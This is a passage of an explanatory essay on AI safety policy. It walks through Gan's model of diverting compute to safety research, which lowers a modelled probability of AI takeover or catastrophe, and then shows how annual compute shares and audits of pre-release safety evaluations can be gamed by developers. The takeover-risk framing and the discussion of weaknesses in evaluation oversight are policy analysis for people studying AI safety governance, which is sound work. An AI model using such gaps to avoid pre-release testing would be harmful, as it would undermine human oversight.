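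In the reference case, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. The regulator first tries a constant allocation for safety research, taken from the customers' share of compute. Gan assumes that the value of services grows with the square root of the compute behind them, so cutting the customers' share from 45% to 35.2% reduces that value by 11.5%. The cut raises safety research's share from 5% to 14.8%.

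Almost three times the compute does not produce three times the progress. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. The new speed of learning, relative to the old one, is:

**½ + ½ × √(14.8 ÷ 5) = 1.36**

Safety knowledge therefore builds up 36% faster, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57.7%.

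Spending the compute earlier lowers the probability of catastrophe further, to 51% under the best schedule Gan found, with the same loss to customers. That schedule has 12 stages. It gives safety research more than a third of all compute at the start and returns to 5% halfway through the development of capabilities. Early knowledge reduces all later danger, and using compute for safety early takes less from customers because the models and the fleet are still small.

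Gan also starts the model at a 25% probability of catastrophe, and the same approach reduces it to 14%. This is not independent support for the first result. The model adds up danger over time as cumulative hazard, from which it calculates the probability:

**Probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−cumulative hazard)**

A fall from 75% to 51% means that cumulative hazard drops from 1.39 to 0.71, and a fall from 25% to 14% means that it drops from 0.29 to 0.15. Both are reductions of about 49%, so the model roughly halves cumulative hazard regardless of the starting level.

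### Where the halving comes from

The size of that reduction depends on a judgment about how productive safety research is. The AI Futures Project gave the example of a 75% chance of AI takeover at full speed and around 40% if regulators limited each company's risk. Gan interprets the 40% as the risk with a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, then sets the productivity of safety research so that the model reproduces that figure. Gan therefore assumes that a year of safety work at the ordinary 5% share removes about 63% of the cumulative hazard, and keeps this proportion almost unchanged for the lower starting risk.

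The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about these figures, and no experiment has measured how much danger a GPU-hour of safety research removes. Gan therefore presents the results as consequences of the chosen inputs, not as forecasts. The results show that the timing of safety compute could matter a great deal if such research works well, but they are much weaker evidence that it does work well.

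Gan tests less favourable assumptions with constant allocations. In one case, safety research is less productive, its lessons apply only partly to stronger models, and the work also advances capabilities. The probability of catastrophe is then 98% even with the larger safety share. If danger continues after the takeoff period, the figure is 99%. The starting risk is also higher in these cases, so the figures don't isolate how much less the safety compute achieves. They do show that extra safety compute alone may leave the risk extremely high.

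The claim that taking compute from customers for safety research leaves capability dates unchanged also holds only if that research doesn't itself improve capabilities. If it does, the shift brings dangerous capabilities forward. The difficulty of separating safety research from capabilities research would therefore affect the policy's outcome as well as its audit.

Whether to take the compute from customers or from capability research also depends on the inputs. In the main case, customers are the better source if they can use the compute that research releases at the end of the takeoff period, because finishing sooner is then valuable. If they can't use it, research is the better source. Research is also the better source in either case if it starts with more than about 64% of compute. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went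 to uses other than serving paying customers, which leads Gan to favour slowing capability research there. However, the 73% includes free users and some safety work, so the true research share could be below 64%.

The model also has only one company, which carries out the allocation exactly as instructed, and a regulator who can see every use of compute. OpenAI's experience suggests that both assumptions are optimistic. A company under commercial pressure may provide less compute than it should, and a regulator might not notice without accounts like those Dean and Larsen propose.

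Gan's safety share goes to research that produces knowledge that makes later models less dangerous. An evaluation reduces danger only if someone acts on the result by fixing the model, strengthening its safeguards or holding it back.

### Why an annual share doesn't guarantee a window

Even a share delivered in full may not provide enough machines when testers need them. The table shows three annual shares for the developer with 24,000 GPUs, assuming that each is spread evenly over the year and that all of it is available for evaluation.

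| Share of compute | GPUs at any time | GPU-hours per year | Time for a 300,000 GPU-hour evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57% | 137 | 1.2 million | 91 days |
| 5% | 1,200 | 10.5 million | 10.4 days |
| 20% | 4,800 | 42 million | 2.6 days |

The smallest share equals the 137-GPU partition in the worked example, which was too slow for a ten-day window. A 5% share supplies almost nine times the compute that four evaluations a year need, but falls just short of the 1,250 GPUs needed to finish one in ten days. With a 20% share, the longest attempt or the human work limits how quickly an evaluation finishes. Other safety researchers would be using most of a 5% or 20% share, so the evaluation team would need priority over them during its window.

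An annual promise also does not require a company to spread the compute evenly over the year. A company could give its safety teams extra machines in quiet months and none in the two weeks before a launch, and still report the promised share at year's end. OpenAI's alleged treatment of its alignment team shows how open-ended a four-year total can be, since a company can delay delivery until the final year.

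Reporting compute use every two weeks helps, but it doesn't guarantee that safety tests happen before release. For example, a developer could release a model on day 8 of a reporting period and run the evaluation on 2,083 GPUs from day 9 to day 14. The disclosure would show the planned 300,000 GPU-hours of safety evaluation, even though all the tests took place after release.

If an audit counts only hours used for evaluation, a company may miss its evaluation share even though it kept the machines available as promised. When a checkpoint is late, reserved GPUs that stand empty are counted as idle, and those that run best-effort training jobs are counted as capabilities work. The rule could therefore discourage the company from reserving machines in advance, or encourage it to fill the time with pointless tests.

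A share does have an advantage over fixed dates when plans change. During a stop like OpenAI's in September 2026, a team with fixed dates loses its window, while a team with an annual share can use the compute later. The team can also use its share between releases for work such as building test environments and improving elicitation methods.

A developer could, for example, commit both 2% of its compute each year to safety evaluation, including preparation, and at least 1,250 GPUs for ten days before any model is used internally or sold. It would reserve those GPUs for specific dates. Dean and Larsen's proposed log could then serve as proof, because every entry includes a time window as well as GPU-hours. An auditor could compare the times of the evaluation jobs with the date staff or customers first used the model.
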